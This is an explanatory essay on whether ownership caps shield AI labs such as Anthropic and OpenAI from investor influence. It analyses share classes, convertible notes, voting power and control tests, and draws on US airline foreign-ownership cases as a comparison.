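# Do ownership percentage caps prevent outside influence over AI developers?

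## What an ownership cap limits and what it is meant to protect

An ownership cap is a legal or contractual limit on the percentage of a company that one holder, or one class of holders, may own. Governments have long used caps to prevent foreign control of airlines and broadcasters. Contracts between frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) and some of their largest investors now include caps too.

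Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which models train and run. Few organisations can supply either on that scale, and those that can want profit, sales or early access to the technology in return. The lab has to decide whether each model is safe enough to release, and a cautious decision may cost its backers money. People who favour ownership caps hope to stop backers from making that decision for the lab. Whether a cap can do so depends on what a given percentage of the shares entitles its holder to.

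### What a share confers

A share usually gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value and a vote. The claim pays off when the company distributes profits or the holder sells. Shareholders vote to elect directors and to approve a few large matters, such as mergers. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive and staff decide whether to release a model. A shareholder who wants to change a safety decision by voting therefore has to go through the directors and then the chief executive and staff, and needs allies unless it holds a majority.

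A company can also separate economic rights from voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Class N holders are mainly business partners. A single founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no claim on the company's value. A reader who learns that a firm "owns 14 percent" of a lab may therefore learn a lot about the firm's wealth without learning how many votes it has.

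### Three kinds of percentage line

People use the word "cap" loosely, and it helps to ask what happens to an investor who reaches the line.

An investor cannot exceed an ownership cap set by law, even if the company agrees. US law, for example, bars foreigners from holding more than 25 percent of the voting interest in a US airline.

A contractual cap binds only the parties who signed it, and they can usually change it. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports from court documents that a contract limits Google's stake in Anthropic to 15 percent. Part of Amazon's investment is in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes Amazon as capping its stake at 12 percent. But *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after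 today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent when Anthropic listed, and describes the 12 percent figure more narrowly, as a limit on when the notes may convert. Amazon can also waive this limit. Investors often accept conversion limits to avoid crossing a regulatory or accounting threshold, and that may be the purpose here. But a limit that the investor can lift by itself gives the lab little protection from that investor.

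The third kind is a threshold, which triggers a review, a filing or a disclosure but forbids nothing. CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, uses several thresholds when it reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Under *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a foreign investor with 25 percent or more of the votes has a "substantial interest", which can oblige the parties to notify the committee. The investor may still exceed 25 percent if the committee clears the investment. A more lenient rule covers holdings of 10 percent or less, but only if they are purely passive investments, so a foreign fund that holds 8 percent and plans to steer the company does not qualify.

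Ownership thresholds can still shape deals. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that the large technology companies keep their stakes in AI labs below controlling size "only because that would actually raise red flags". This is a commentator's guess about motive, though a plausible one. If it is right, thresholds do limit stakes, but they also give investors a reason to seek influence by means other than shares.

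### Control and influence

Control is the power to decide a matter for the company, or to block it. Influence is the ability to change the company's decision without that power, for example by threatening to harm the company.

In an invented example, a cloud company called Pine holds 9 percent of a lab called Larch in non-voting shares and rents Larch two thirds of the chips it uses. Larch's safety staff want to hold back a new model for four months. Pine's chief executive calls to tell them that he respects the decision, but that the chip contract comes up for renewal in the spring and other customers are waiting. Larch releases the model after six weeks. Pine influenced the decision but did not control it, because Larch could have held out and risked losing the chip contract.

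Now suppose the investment agreement bars Larch from delaying a planned release by more than sixty days without Pine's written consent. Pine refuses, so the delay ends on day sixty. In this case, Pine controlled the decision. Its stake was 9 percent in both cases, and capping it at 4 percent would not have changed either outcome.

The phone call in the first version is also optional. If Larch's managers know when the contract expires, they may shorten the delay without waiting for a call. This kind of influence leaves almost no evidence, so it is hard to regulate and easy to deny.

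Regulators define control differently. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision on whether the two companies had effectively merged, treats a right to veto proposed policies as a form of "material influence" and reserves "de facto control" for the ability to determine policy. The American definition, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, is wider. In one of its examples, a foreign investor with 9 percent of the shares and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives, has control. The American definition is more practical for safety decisions, because a party that can block the delay of a release in effect makes the release decision.

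### The decisions at stake

Safety governance consists of the people, rules and procedures that determine whether a lab trains, releases, restricts or withdraws a model on safety grounds. Five decisions matter most when an outsider pressures the lab.

- Releasing or withholding a model. This includes delays, releases to a small group of users, and withdrawal after launch. Every week of delay costs sales, both for the lab and for any cloud company that resells the model.
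- Changing the published safety framework, the document in which a lab sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A quiet edit here can matter more than any single release, since it moves the standard for all the later ones.
- Refusing a use. A lab may decline to let a customer use its models for, say, surveillance or weapons. The customer may be a large one.
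- Reporting an incident to a regulator or the public. An investor about to sell shares might prefer silence, as might a supplier whose own security failed.
- Appointing the people who make the other four decisions. This is the slowest route and the most thorough.

Shareholder votes bear directly only on the last of these.

### The outsiders and the two labs

An outsider is any party other than the lab's management, its staff, or a body that exists to guard its mission. Outsiders differ in what they could withhold. Cloud companies supply compute and resell models, while chip makers supply the hardware and sometimes the credit to pay for it. Venture funds supply money and often want to sell their shares at a good price within some years. Sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of states, whose interests may go beyond the return. Governments are also customers, and they have tools that no shareholder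 has. For example, in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). The department was not acting as a shareholder, so no ownership cap could have affected the dispute.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit and set up a for-profit company in 2019. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, is still attached to that company. Microsoft was its first very large backer, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced another $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February 2026. OpenAI is still private. It ruled out a 2026 listing on safety grounds, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), and now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was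 founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 and listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Most of its board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Its largest outside backers are Amazon and Google, which together held 28 percent at the listing. Nolan also names Microsoft, Nvidia, several venture firms (including Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures and Sequoia) and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

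Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both labs. Lichtenberg reports Anthropic's warning to investors that it competes with Amazon, Google and Microsoft even though all three also fund it, buy from it and resell its models.

### The case for caps and the case against

A cap is easy to check. Anthropic's final prospectus gives the holdings of Amazon and Google to a tenth of a percent, and anyone can compare those figures with a limit. Investigating who really runs a company is much more work. The CMA's investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI lasted from December 2023 to March 2025, and the two companies were still rewriting their agreements in January 2025. The regulator conceded that no "bright line" separates influence from control. A cap provides a bright line, since an investor with 16 percent under a 15 percent ceiling is in breach regardless of its intentions.

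Caps also guard against the worst case, a takeover. A buyer that takes over a lab can replace the directors, then the executives, then the safety staff, and then no longer needs to pressure anyone. A holder with 15 percent of the votes cannot do this alone. A smaller stake should also weaken the motive to interfere, but even a 1 percent stake in Anthropic was worth about $15 billion at its listing value of about $1.5 trillion, which is enough to motivate interference.

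The objection to caps is that they measure only one of several means of influence. In the eCFR's text of the CFIUS examples, a foreign investor that holds 7 percent of a company's voting shares and can terminate the company's significant contracts has control, while one that holds 20 percent and has irrevocably agreed to stay passive does not. A 10 percent cap would have allowed the first investment and blocked the second.

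Microsoft's position at OpenAI is the best-documented example. When the CMA decided the case, Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and its formal governance rights were mostly the ordinary protections of a financial investor. The CMA still found "a high level of material influence", and Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The CMA examined three sources of influence: investment and governance, the supply of compute, and rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. An ownership cap would have limited only part of the first. The 2019 partnership also restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital, as Fortune (2025) reported when a new agreement lifted the restriction. Such a restriction makes it harder for a lab to defy its existing backer, because the lab cannot freely raise money elsewhere.

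OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. At first it denied that Microsoft had even material influence, and stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. Later it described Microsoft's position on five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as potential sources of leverage. The CMA redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the examples concerned safety. The legal test also concerned OpenAI's behaviour in the marketplace, so the finding is highly relevant to when OpenAI releases a model and much less relevant to whether it reports an incident.

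Other investors in AI labs, like Microsoft, have held more than equity. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships and found consultation, control and exclusivity rights, billions of dollars in cloud spending commitments, and access to sensitive technical and business information. They also noted the time and technical work a lab needs to switch from one provider's chips to another's. Prospective funding can matter as much as money already invested. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI cut both the size and the target valuation of its latest fundraising after investor interest fell short. An ownership cap doesn't apply to prospective investors because they don't own a stake yet, but they can still attach conditions to their money.

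### The question to ask of each lever

Caps can still be useful, but the size of a stake is not enough to judge outside influence. It is more useful to ask, for each of the five safety decisions, who can make it, who can block it, and who can penalize the developer for it.

The first two parts can be answered from the charter, the rules for electing directors, and the clauses that require an investor's consent. The third takes judgment, because almost every business partner can cause a lab some difficulty. The CMA's approach to AI partnerships is a sensible guide here. It asks whether an arrangement makes the lab so dependent on the other party that the other party can steer it. If Larch rented a tenth of its chips from Pine and could replace them within a month, the call about the spring renewal would be an annoyance. If Larch rented two thirds of its chips from Pine and needed a year to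 replace them, the call could determine when the model comes out.

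## Counting a stake in shares, votes and convertible debt

A stake is the holder's shares divided by all the company's shares, and people can reasonably disagree about both numbers. The company may owe shares that it has not issued yet. The holder may own debt that can convert into shares, or may act together with another holder. Votes have to be counted separately from shares.

The final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 listing gives exact share counts for Amazon and Google, so their stakes can be calculated from real figures. Before that, court documents from 2025 had put Google's stake at roughly 14 percent, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Amazon had disclosed no percentage.

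### Choosing the denominator

After the listing, Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding, meaning issued and held by someone. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the final prospectus, gives this count and two others. The smaller leaves out 847 million shares that Anthropic contributed to its Public Benefit Fund, because a wholly owned subsidiary holds them and accountants do not count shares that a company in effect holds in itself. The larger adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue later for staff options and unvested staff shares, Amazon's remaining convertible notes, a promise to match donations, and past acquisitions.

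| Shares counted | Number | Amazon's stake | Google's stake | Company's value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting basis | 12.37 billion | 15.7% | 14.3% | $1.03 trillion |
| Outstanding | 13.22 billion | 14.6% | 13.4% | $1.10 trillion |
| Outstanding plus shares Anthropic may have to issue | 18.14 billion | 10.7% | 9.8% | $1.51 trillion |

Amazon holds the same 1,936,452,353 shares in every row. The press reported the stakes from the middle row but the company's value from the bottom row. As a result, a reader who divides Lichtenberg's figure for Amazon's holding, about $161 billion, by the headline valuation of $1.5 trillion gets 10.7 percent and may think Amazon owns less than it does.

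The bottom row is also misleading because it includes the shares from Amazon's notes in the company's total but not in Amazon's holding. Including them in both gives Amazon a stake of 19.2 percent on the widest count.

The right denominator depends on the question. Outstanding shares work for measuring who owns the company today. The accounting basis is also defensible, since the value of the shares held by the subsidiary belongs indirectly to all the other shareholders for as long as the subsidiary keeps them. The widest count is better for measuring what an investor could end up with, provided that the numerator includes the shares the investor's own notes could convert into.

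Ownership percentages should also be given with a date, because they can change within days. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) put Amazon's stake at 14.7 percent and Google's at 13.7 percent, two days before the final figures of 14.6 and 13.4 percent. Both sets were correct when Anthropic filed them. Google had promised to spend $10 billion whatever the share price. At $74, the middle of the expected range, that would have bought 135 million shares, but at the final price of $83 it bought 120 million. Anthropic also sold more shares to the public than it had planned, which increased the total number of shares used to calculate every holder's percentage.

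### Counting votes separately

Amazon and Google hold only non-voting Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class N share generally converts into a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party. Amazon therefore cannot gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary. But if it sold its whole holding to unaffiliated buyers, they would receive up to 1.94 billion votes that nobody can cast today.

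The owner of a share and the person who votes it can also differ. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing. A proxy authorizes someone to vote another shareholder's shares, and these two give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of two charities. Anyone counting votes from a list of owners would attribute those votes to the charities.

On general matters, Class A shareholders split the 49.9 percent of the votes that the founders don't hold. A fund with a tenth of all Class A shares would have just under 5 percent of the total vote.

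Disclosure rules are also often based on votes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus defines its principal holders and related persons by their voting securities. Amazon and Google hold no voting securities, so the sections meant to disclose related parties leave out these powerful outsiders, even though they have the largest commercial relationships with the company.

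The holder of a large non-voting stake can still influence the company in one way, by selling or threatening to sell. Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, or about 980 million shares, and Amazon holds roughly twice that many. A rapid sale would push the price down, hurt employees who hold shares, and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new ones. Amazon could threaten such a sale if it disliked a delayed release. The threat would not be very credible, because Amazon would be selling at a falling price, but a holder that wanted to leave anyway would lose less by carrying it out. An ownership cap limits this influence, because selling a smaller stake does less damage.

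### Adding convertible notes

The 14.6 percent leaves out Amazon's remaining convertible notes because they are not yet shares. Conversion would create new shares, so counting the notes means adding those shares to both Amazon's holding and the company's total. A holder with *a* shares out of *S* that converts notes into *n* new shares would own (*a* + *n*) ÷ (*S* + *n*) of the company.

| | At the listing | New shares from notes | After full conversion |
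|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's shares | 1,936,452,353 | 1,547,676,309 | 3,484,128,662 |
| All outstanding shares | 13,219,642,276 | 1,547,676,309 | 14,767,318,585 |
| Amazon's stake | 14.6% | | 23.6% |
| Google's stake | 13.4% | | 12.0% |

Dividing 3.48 billion by 13.22 billion, without adding the converted notes to the total, gives 26.4 percent, which is nearly three points too high. The error grows with the size of the notes.

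Google's line in the table shows dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues shares to somebody else. Google would go from 13.4 to 12.0 percent without selling any shares. Every other holder's percentage would shrink by the same proportion, a little over a tenth. Dilution also helps explain why Google bought another $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing but still finished with a smaller percentage than the court documents reported in 2025.

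The size of an investment is a poor guide to the stake it buys. Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through convertible notes. According to Technopolis News, the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them. At the listing, they gave Amazon a claim to 1.84 billion shares. Nvidia paid $10 billion that same week for 120 million shares at $83 each, or 0.9 percent of the company. Amazon's smaller sum bought a claim to about fifteen times as many shares because Amazon lent the money when Anthropic was worth far less.

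Dollar values are no better as a measure, because they can differ for the same number of shares. Cape Fear Advisors compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that, on 30 September 2026, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. The shares behind the notes, the same number in each case, were worth $152.8 billion at the listing price.

Even that number could change. The notes that Amazon kept after the listing convert at the lowest of three prices: about $3.37, the offering price, and a ten-day average of the market price. While Anthropic trades above $3.37, the share count does not change. If the price fell below that, the same debt would convert into more shares, and Amazon's potential stake would grow as the share price fell. Anthropic's shares would first have to lose about 96 percent of their listing value, so this is unlikely. It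 would be a realistic possibility at a young company whose notes convert at close to its current share price.

### Adding holders who act together

Any sensible measure counts a parent company and its subsidiary as one holder, since the parent decides for both. Rijo lists Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud subsidiary, as the party to some of Anthropic's financing agreements, and its interest should be counted as part of Amazon's. A written agreement between holders to vote the same way has much the same effect as common ownership.

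Companies with a shared interest are harder to classify. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Like Amazon, these seven suppliers of chips and computing services earn money when Anthropic buys more compute. Together, the eight companies hold at least 29.5 percent of the outstanding shares, and they would hold 36.9 percent if all of Amazon's notes were converted.

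Still, treating them as a single holder would go too far. The seven signed their purchase agreements "severally and not jointly", so none is responsible for another's purchase. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with each other in cloud services, and Google's chips compete with Nvidia's. The seven also have no ordinary votes to pool. Their combined stake is useful for judging how much of the company its suppliers own, but it is misleading as an estimate of any one firm's strength.

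A cap on each investor's stake doesn't limit how much a group of investors can own together. Under a cap of 14.99 percent each, six cloud and chip companies could own nearly 90 percent of a lab. The US limit on foreign ownership of airlines avoids this gap because it adds all foreign holders' stakes together.

### Google's ceiling

Cape Fear Advisors put Google's ceiling at 14.99 percent, which other reports round to 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the agreement for Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing said the number of shares could be cut if the full purchase would exceed a contractual ownership threshold. The rest of the money would then go into a note.

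Suppose an invented lab, Larch, has 1,000 shares. The cloud company Pine owns 140 of them under a 15 percent ceiling and has agreed to buy 20 new ones. Buying all 20 would give Pine 160 of 1,020 shares, or 15.7 percent. Buying 11 would give it 151 of 1,011, or 14.9 percent, and one more would put it above 15 percent. Pine therefore buys 11 shares and lends Larch the price of the other nine.

Larch receives all of the money from Pine. The ceiling has changed the form of the investment but not its amount, and Pine is now a creditor as well as a shareholder. If Larch fails, creditors get paid before shareholders.

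The clause had no effect at Anthropic's listing, since Google's $10 billion bought its full 120 million shares. If the ceiling applies to outstanding shares, it left Google room to buy about 207 million more from other shareholders, worth about $17 billion at the listing price, or about 243 million more from Anthropic itself, worth about $20 billion. The limit is higher for purchases from Anthropic because newly issued shares increase the total number outstanding.

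It is less clear whom the ceiling protects. Google's shares carry no ordinary votes whatever percentage it owns, so the ceiling does not limit its ordinary voting power. It does limit Google's financial interest and the size of the block it could one day sell. The 14.99 percent figure suggests that the drafters wanted to avoid a rule that applies from 15 percent, which could matter to either party. EconoTimes does not mention a right for Google to lift the ceiling by itself, but a short news item is weak evidence that no such right exists. If lifting the ceiling requires Anthropic's agreement, it gives the lab some protection, though Anthropic might agree if it needed money badly enough.

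### Amazon's 12 percent limit

Amazon held 14.6 percent after the listing, despite the 12 percent limit on converting its notes. The contract must measure the 12 percent in a way that allows this, and the share counts narrow down the possibilities.

Amazon's holding at the listing included about 1,644 million Class N shares converted from preferred stock, a class that private companies commonly sell to investors. Another 293 million shares came from convertible notes. The shares from preferred stock alone made up 12.4 percent of the outstanding shares. If the contract measured Amazon's stake against outstanding shares and counted everything Amazon owned, those shares would have left no room under the cap to convert any notes. The contract must therefore use a larger total or exclude some of Amazon's shares.

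A larger total seems more likely than the other explanation, which would require the contract to leave out about 350 million of Amazon's shares. If Amazon converted notes right up to the limit, its 1,936 million shares were exactly 12 percent of the total, which puts that total at about 16.1 billion. This falls between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion in the widest count. Without Amazon's own unconverted notes, the widest count drops to 16.6 billion, and Amazon's stake would be 11.7 percent. This is close to the limit but not equal to it, so the contract probably counts many of the shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others, though not on quite the same terms as the prospectus.

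A 12 percent limit therefore allowed Amazon to own what most people would count as 14.6 percent of the company. Outsiders can easily check a cap only if they know which shares it counts.

The limit also applies to what Amazon holds at any one time, not to the total it can receive over the years. After the listing, the remaining notes became what the prospectus calls rollover notes. They convert at the end of each quarter as room under the cap opens, or Anthropic repays them in cash at maturity. Room opens when Anthropic issues shares to others or when Amazon sells some of its own. If Anthropic issued a billion new shares to staff and investors, Amazon could convert notes into at least 120 million shares. Amazon could also sell 100 million shares, convert notes into about as many new ones, and repeat this until no notes were left, without exceeding 12 percent at the end of any quarter.

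Amazon could also have waived the limit instead of waiting, but chose not to. The right to waive it is very valuable. The remaining notes represent roughly $5.2 billion of the original principal, if the principal divides in proportion to the shares, while the shares they convert into were worth about $128 billion at the listing price. Without that right, Amazon might lose most of the difference if the notes matured before there was enough room under the limit to convert them.

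This suggests that the limit mainly serves Amazon. Anthropic has its own reasons to want the notes converted. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes it owed, and it recorded a $94.3 billion charge for this in the first nine months of 2026. Conversion would end such charges. The limit does benefit the other shareholders by slowing their dilution, but Amazon decides how long that benefit lasts. None of this affects who can vote on Anthropic's directors, since Amazon's new shares would also be Class N.

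### From votes to voting power

Even when outsiders hold votes in a company, their percentage of the votes is a poor measure of their power. A holder's power depends on how often their votes can turn a losing side into a winning one, which the Banzhaf index measures. The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting in local government.

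Computing the index starts with a list of every group of holders that could win a vote together. A holder has a swing in each of these groups that would lose if that holder left. A holder's index is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings for all holders.

Suppose a company has four shareholders with 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of the votes, and a motion needs more than half to pass.

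| Winning group | Combined votes | Members whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 25 | 65% | 40 and 25 |
| 40, 20 | 60% | 40 and 20 |
| 40, 15 | 55% | 40 and 15 |
| 40, 25, 20 | 85% | 40 |
| 40, 25, 15 | 80% | 40 |
| 40, 20, 15 | 75% | 40 |
| 25, 20, 15 | 60% | 25, 20 and 15 |
| All four | 100% | None |

The largest holder has six of the twelve swings and the other three have two each, so its index is one half and each of theirs is one sixth. The holder with 15 percent has as much voting power as the holder with 25 percent, because each can win only by joining the largest holder or by uniting with the other two smaller holders.

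Suppose the 40 percent holder in this company is its founder, and a new rule limits every outsider to 20 percent. The holder with 25 percent sells five points to the holder with 15, so the outsiders have 20 each. Every group that won before still wins, with the same swings, so the cap has forced a large sale of shares without changing anyone's voting power.

A tighter cap could strengthen the founder. With a limit of 12 percent, the three outsiders would hold 36 percent between them, and the 24 percent they sold might go to thousands of small shareholders. Many small shareholders do not vote. If none of them voted, the founder would cast 40 of every 76 votes and win alone. People who trust the founder on safety may welcome this, but the rule would have moved power from the outsiders to the founder, not to the company as a whole.

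Alliances can change the result just as much. If the 15 percent holder depends on the 40 percent holder for business and always votes the same way, the two form a block of 55 percent and the others can never affect the outcome. The index treats every possible group as equally likely, so it doesn't reflect this alliance unless the person computing it combines the two holders first. It also counts only votes, so a supplier that could cut off a lab's chips scores zero if it owns no voting shares.

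Voting power also changes in jumps. If the founder's stake grew from 40 to 49 percent and the three outsiders held 17 percent each, the outsiders could still win together with 51 percent, and the index would not change. At 50.1 percent, the founder wins every simple-majority vote, and no other holder has any swings, even one with all of the remaining 49.9 percent. Anthropic's Class A shareholders are in this powerless position on general matters, and Amazon would be too if its shares could vote.

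A higher threshold gives the smaller holders some power. If a company's charter requires two thirds of the votes for a decision, and the holders have 50.1, 30 and 19.9 percent, the largest holder needs the support of one of the other two. Its index falls from 1 to 3/5, and the others' indices rise from 0 to 1/5 each, even though their shareholdings haven't changed.

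## Testing for control beyond the percentage: the airline rules

Anyone with the right filings can count shares, votes and notes, but vetoes, loan terms and supply contracts are harder to assess. The US Department of Transportation has been assessing them for decades because US law lets only airlines that are US citizens fly passengers or cargo between US cities. Foreign investors who want part of that market therefore have a reason to gain as much influence as they can without breaching the ownership limit, and the Department's published decisions describe in detail how some of them did so.

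### The citizenship test

Under the U.S. Code, as it stood in April 2026, a US company that wants to run an airline must meet four conditions:

- US citizens own or control at least 75 percent of the voting interest.
- The president is a US citizen.
- At least two thirds of the directors and other managing officers are US citizens.
- US citizens have actual control of the airline.

An official can usually check the first three from share registers and passports, but the fourth takes judgment. The U.S. Department of Transportation looks at all the circumstances and asks whether a foreigner would have "a substantial ability to influence the carrier's activities", a standard it restated in its *Order Declining Review* (2004). The Department calls this control, but the wording also covers influence. It doesn't need evidence that the foreigner has ever used this ability.

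Regulators developed the actual control test because the 75 percent rule covers only votes. They wrote in a 1983 case that "a dominating influence may be exercised in ways other than through a vote". They had been applying the test for more than thirty years when Congress added it to the statute in December 2003, during a dispute over the delivery company DHL.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2003) went through past decisions and found seven factors that kept recurring.

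| Factor | What counts against the airline |
|---|---|
| Voting rights | Foreign minority owners have disproportionate voting power |
| Vetoes | Foreign minority owners can block major decisions |
| Buy-out clauses | A foreigner can force a buy-out that would endanger the business |
| Total equity | Foreigners hold more than 49 percent, counting non-voting shares |
| Contracts | A foreign customer or supplier can control the airline through a contract |
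| Debt | Loan terms let a foreign lender control the airline |
| Personal ties | A foreigner acts through a US relative or business associate |

In later cases the Department also asked who had founded the airline, who had chosen its managers and who owned its brand.

### KLM's money in Northwest

Non-voting equity was the main issue in 1989, when an investor group called Wings Holdings bought Northwest Airlines. The Dutch airline KLM put up $400 million, more than half of the group's equity, but took only about 5 percent of the votes, well below the legal limit of 25 percent. The Department still made KLM agree to cut its equity share to 25 percent, because it thought such a large investor in the same industry could influence Northwest without votes.

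In 1991 the U.S. Department of Transportation relaxed its limit on KLM's stake in Northwest, letting KLM hold up to 49 percent of the equity as long as it had no more than 25 percent of the votes. A year later it let the two airlines combine their services as if they were one airline. It still treated Northwest as a U.S. citizen because, in its view, close cooperation with a foreign company did not amount to foreign control. The Department has since allowed the same split between equity and votes for certain investors from "open skies" countries, whose treaties with the United States let airlines choose their own routes and fares.

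The open-skies condition is hard to justify as a measure of control. An investor with 49 percent of an airline's equity has the same influence whether or not its home country has signed a treaty. The condition makes more sense as a bargaining tool, since it rewards countries that open their markets to US airlines.

### Astar: a customer with no shares

DHL Airways flew parcels within the United States for DHL, which the German postal company Deutsche Post took over in stages between 2000 and 2002. From May 2001 an American, William Robinson, held 75 percent of the airline's votes and 55 percent of its equity, and a DHL company held the rest. The airline therefore met the numerical tests.

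The Office of Inspector General described a less independent company. Robinson had been a director and major shareholder of a DHL company and made a net profit of $26 million from DHL shares. He appointed three of the airline's four directors: his personal lawyer, the lawyer's brother (also Robinson's financial adviser) and the airline's chief executive. More than 90 percent of the airline's business came from DHL. The Department had still cleared the arrangement in May 2002, after an informal review.

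FedEx and UPS, which together had about 80 percent of the US parcel market, challenged that decision, and Congress ordered a hearing before an administrative law judge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DHL Airways / Astar Air Cargo Controversy*, losing the case would have forced DHL to find another way to serve its US customers.

In July 2003, before the hearing, former Northwest chief executive John Dasburg and two partners bought the airline for $60 million and renamed it Astar. US citizens now owned all the shares, but Astar still got about 90 percent of its revenue from DHL and reserved 38 of its 39 aircraft for DHL's parcels. The judge, Burton Kolko, had to decide whether a customer could control an airline without owning any of it.

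Kolko held that a dominant customer has control only if it can threaten to take away its business and a rational airline would believe the threat. This is a good test of dependence in general, and would work equally well for an AI lab that rents most of its compute from one supplier. The U.S. Department of Transportation agreed with his reasons for thinking that Astar would not believe such a threat from DHL:

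- DHL could not legally fly the parcels itself, and would have had to replace 38 aircraft at once or lose customers.
- DHL had to pay Astar at least $15 million a year for 11 years, whether or not it used the flights. That adds up to $165 million, almost three times what Dasburg's group had paid for the airline.
- Deutsche Post had guaranteed DHL's payments.
- If DHL broke the contract, Astar could sue for substantial damages and could probably get a court order to stop the breach.

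Kolko thought termination might even be a "bonanza" for Astar's owners. He ruled in December 2003 that Astar was a US citizen, and the Department let the ruling stand in May 2004.

The argument about replacement aircraft was weaker than it looked. In August 2003 DHL bought the ground operations of Airborne, another US delivery company, and Airborne's former airline became an independent company that flew for those operations. DHL then had a second large US airline flying for it, which might have made Astar easier to replace. FedEx and UPS did not argue that this mattered, and the Department did not consider it. The payment guarantee is stronger evidence because it would have protected Astar even if DHL had found other planes.

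### Virgin America: refused, then approved

When Virgin America applied for a licence in December 2005, it had, on paper, exactly the US ownership it needed. VAI Partners, an American investment company, held 75 percent of the votes, and Richard Branson's British Virgin Group and two of its executives held the other 25 percent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) still proposed to refuse the licence, for two reasons.

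One was that VAI itself did not count as a US citizen. Most of its money came from hedge funds with investors in the Cayman Islands and elsewhere abroad. The Department normally treats each company in a chain of owners as either wholly American or wholly foreign, and a single foreign partner makes a whole partnership foreign. If foreigners own 4 percent of a partnership that holds 75 percent of an airline, this method counts the full 75 percent as foreign, while multiplying the two percentages gives only 3 percent. The Department multiplies only when the foreign investors are passive and each has a very small stake, and it declined to do so here because Virgin was heavily involved in the airline.

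The other reason was that Virgin had actual control. It had founded the airline, written its business plan, hired its executives and ordered its aircraft before looking for American investors. Those investors had so far put in $10 million, while Virgin had lent about $132 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) describes an agreement that let the investors, in some circumstances, make Virgin buy back their shares at the original price plus 8 percent interest, so they had little to lose. The Department suspected that Virgin had brought them in to make the airline look American.

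Virgin America disputed the findings but offered large changes, and the U.S. Department of Transportation added more. The Department's *Final Order* (2007) approved the airline in May 2007 on condition that it carry out both sets of changes.

| Source of concern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US investors' funds | Included foreign investors | Foreign investors shut out of the airline investment |
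| Virgin's votes | Virgin voted its own shares | An independent trustee votes them |
| Board | Virgin chose three of nine voting directors | Virgin chooses two, and has no right to a seat on the pay committee |
| Chief executive | Fred Reid, whom Branson had appointed in 2004 | A successor within six months |
| Aircraft leases and other major contracts | Changes needed Virgin's consent | No Virgin veto |
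| Loans | Virgin could veto dividends, senior debt and changes to the business | No such vetoes |
| Brand licence | Limited the airline's routes and partners | No limits or royalties on flights without the Virgin name |

Virgin could nominate the trustee, but the American directors had to approve the choice. If those directors saw a conflict between Virgin's interests and those of the other shareholders, the trustee had to vote Virgin's shares in the same proportions as everyone else's. The US investors also agreed to buy another $10 million of shares and lend $20 million.

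Virgin's stake was about 25 percent before and after these changes. The Department made the airline acceptable by changing the rights that came with the stake, the loans and the brand.

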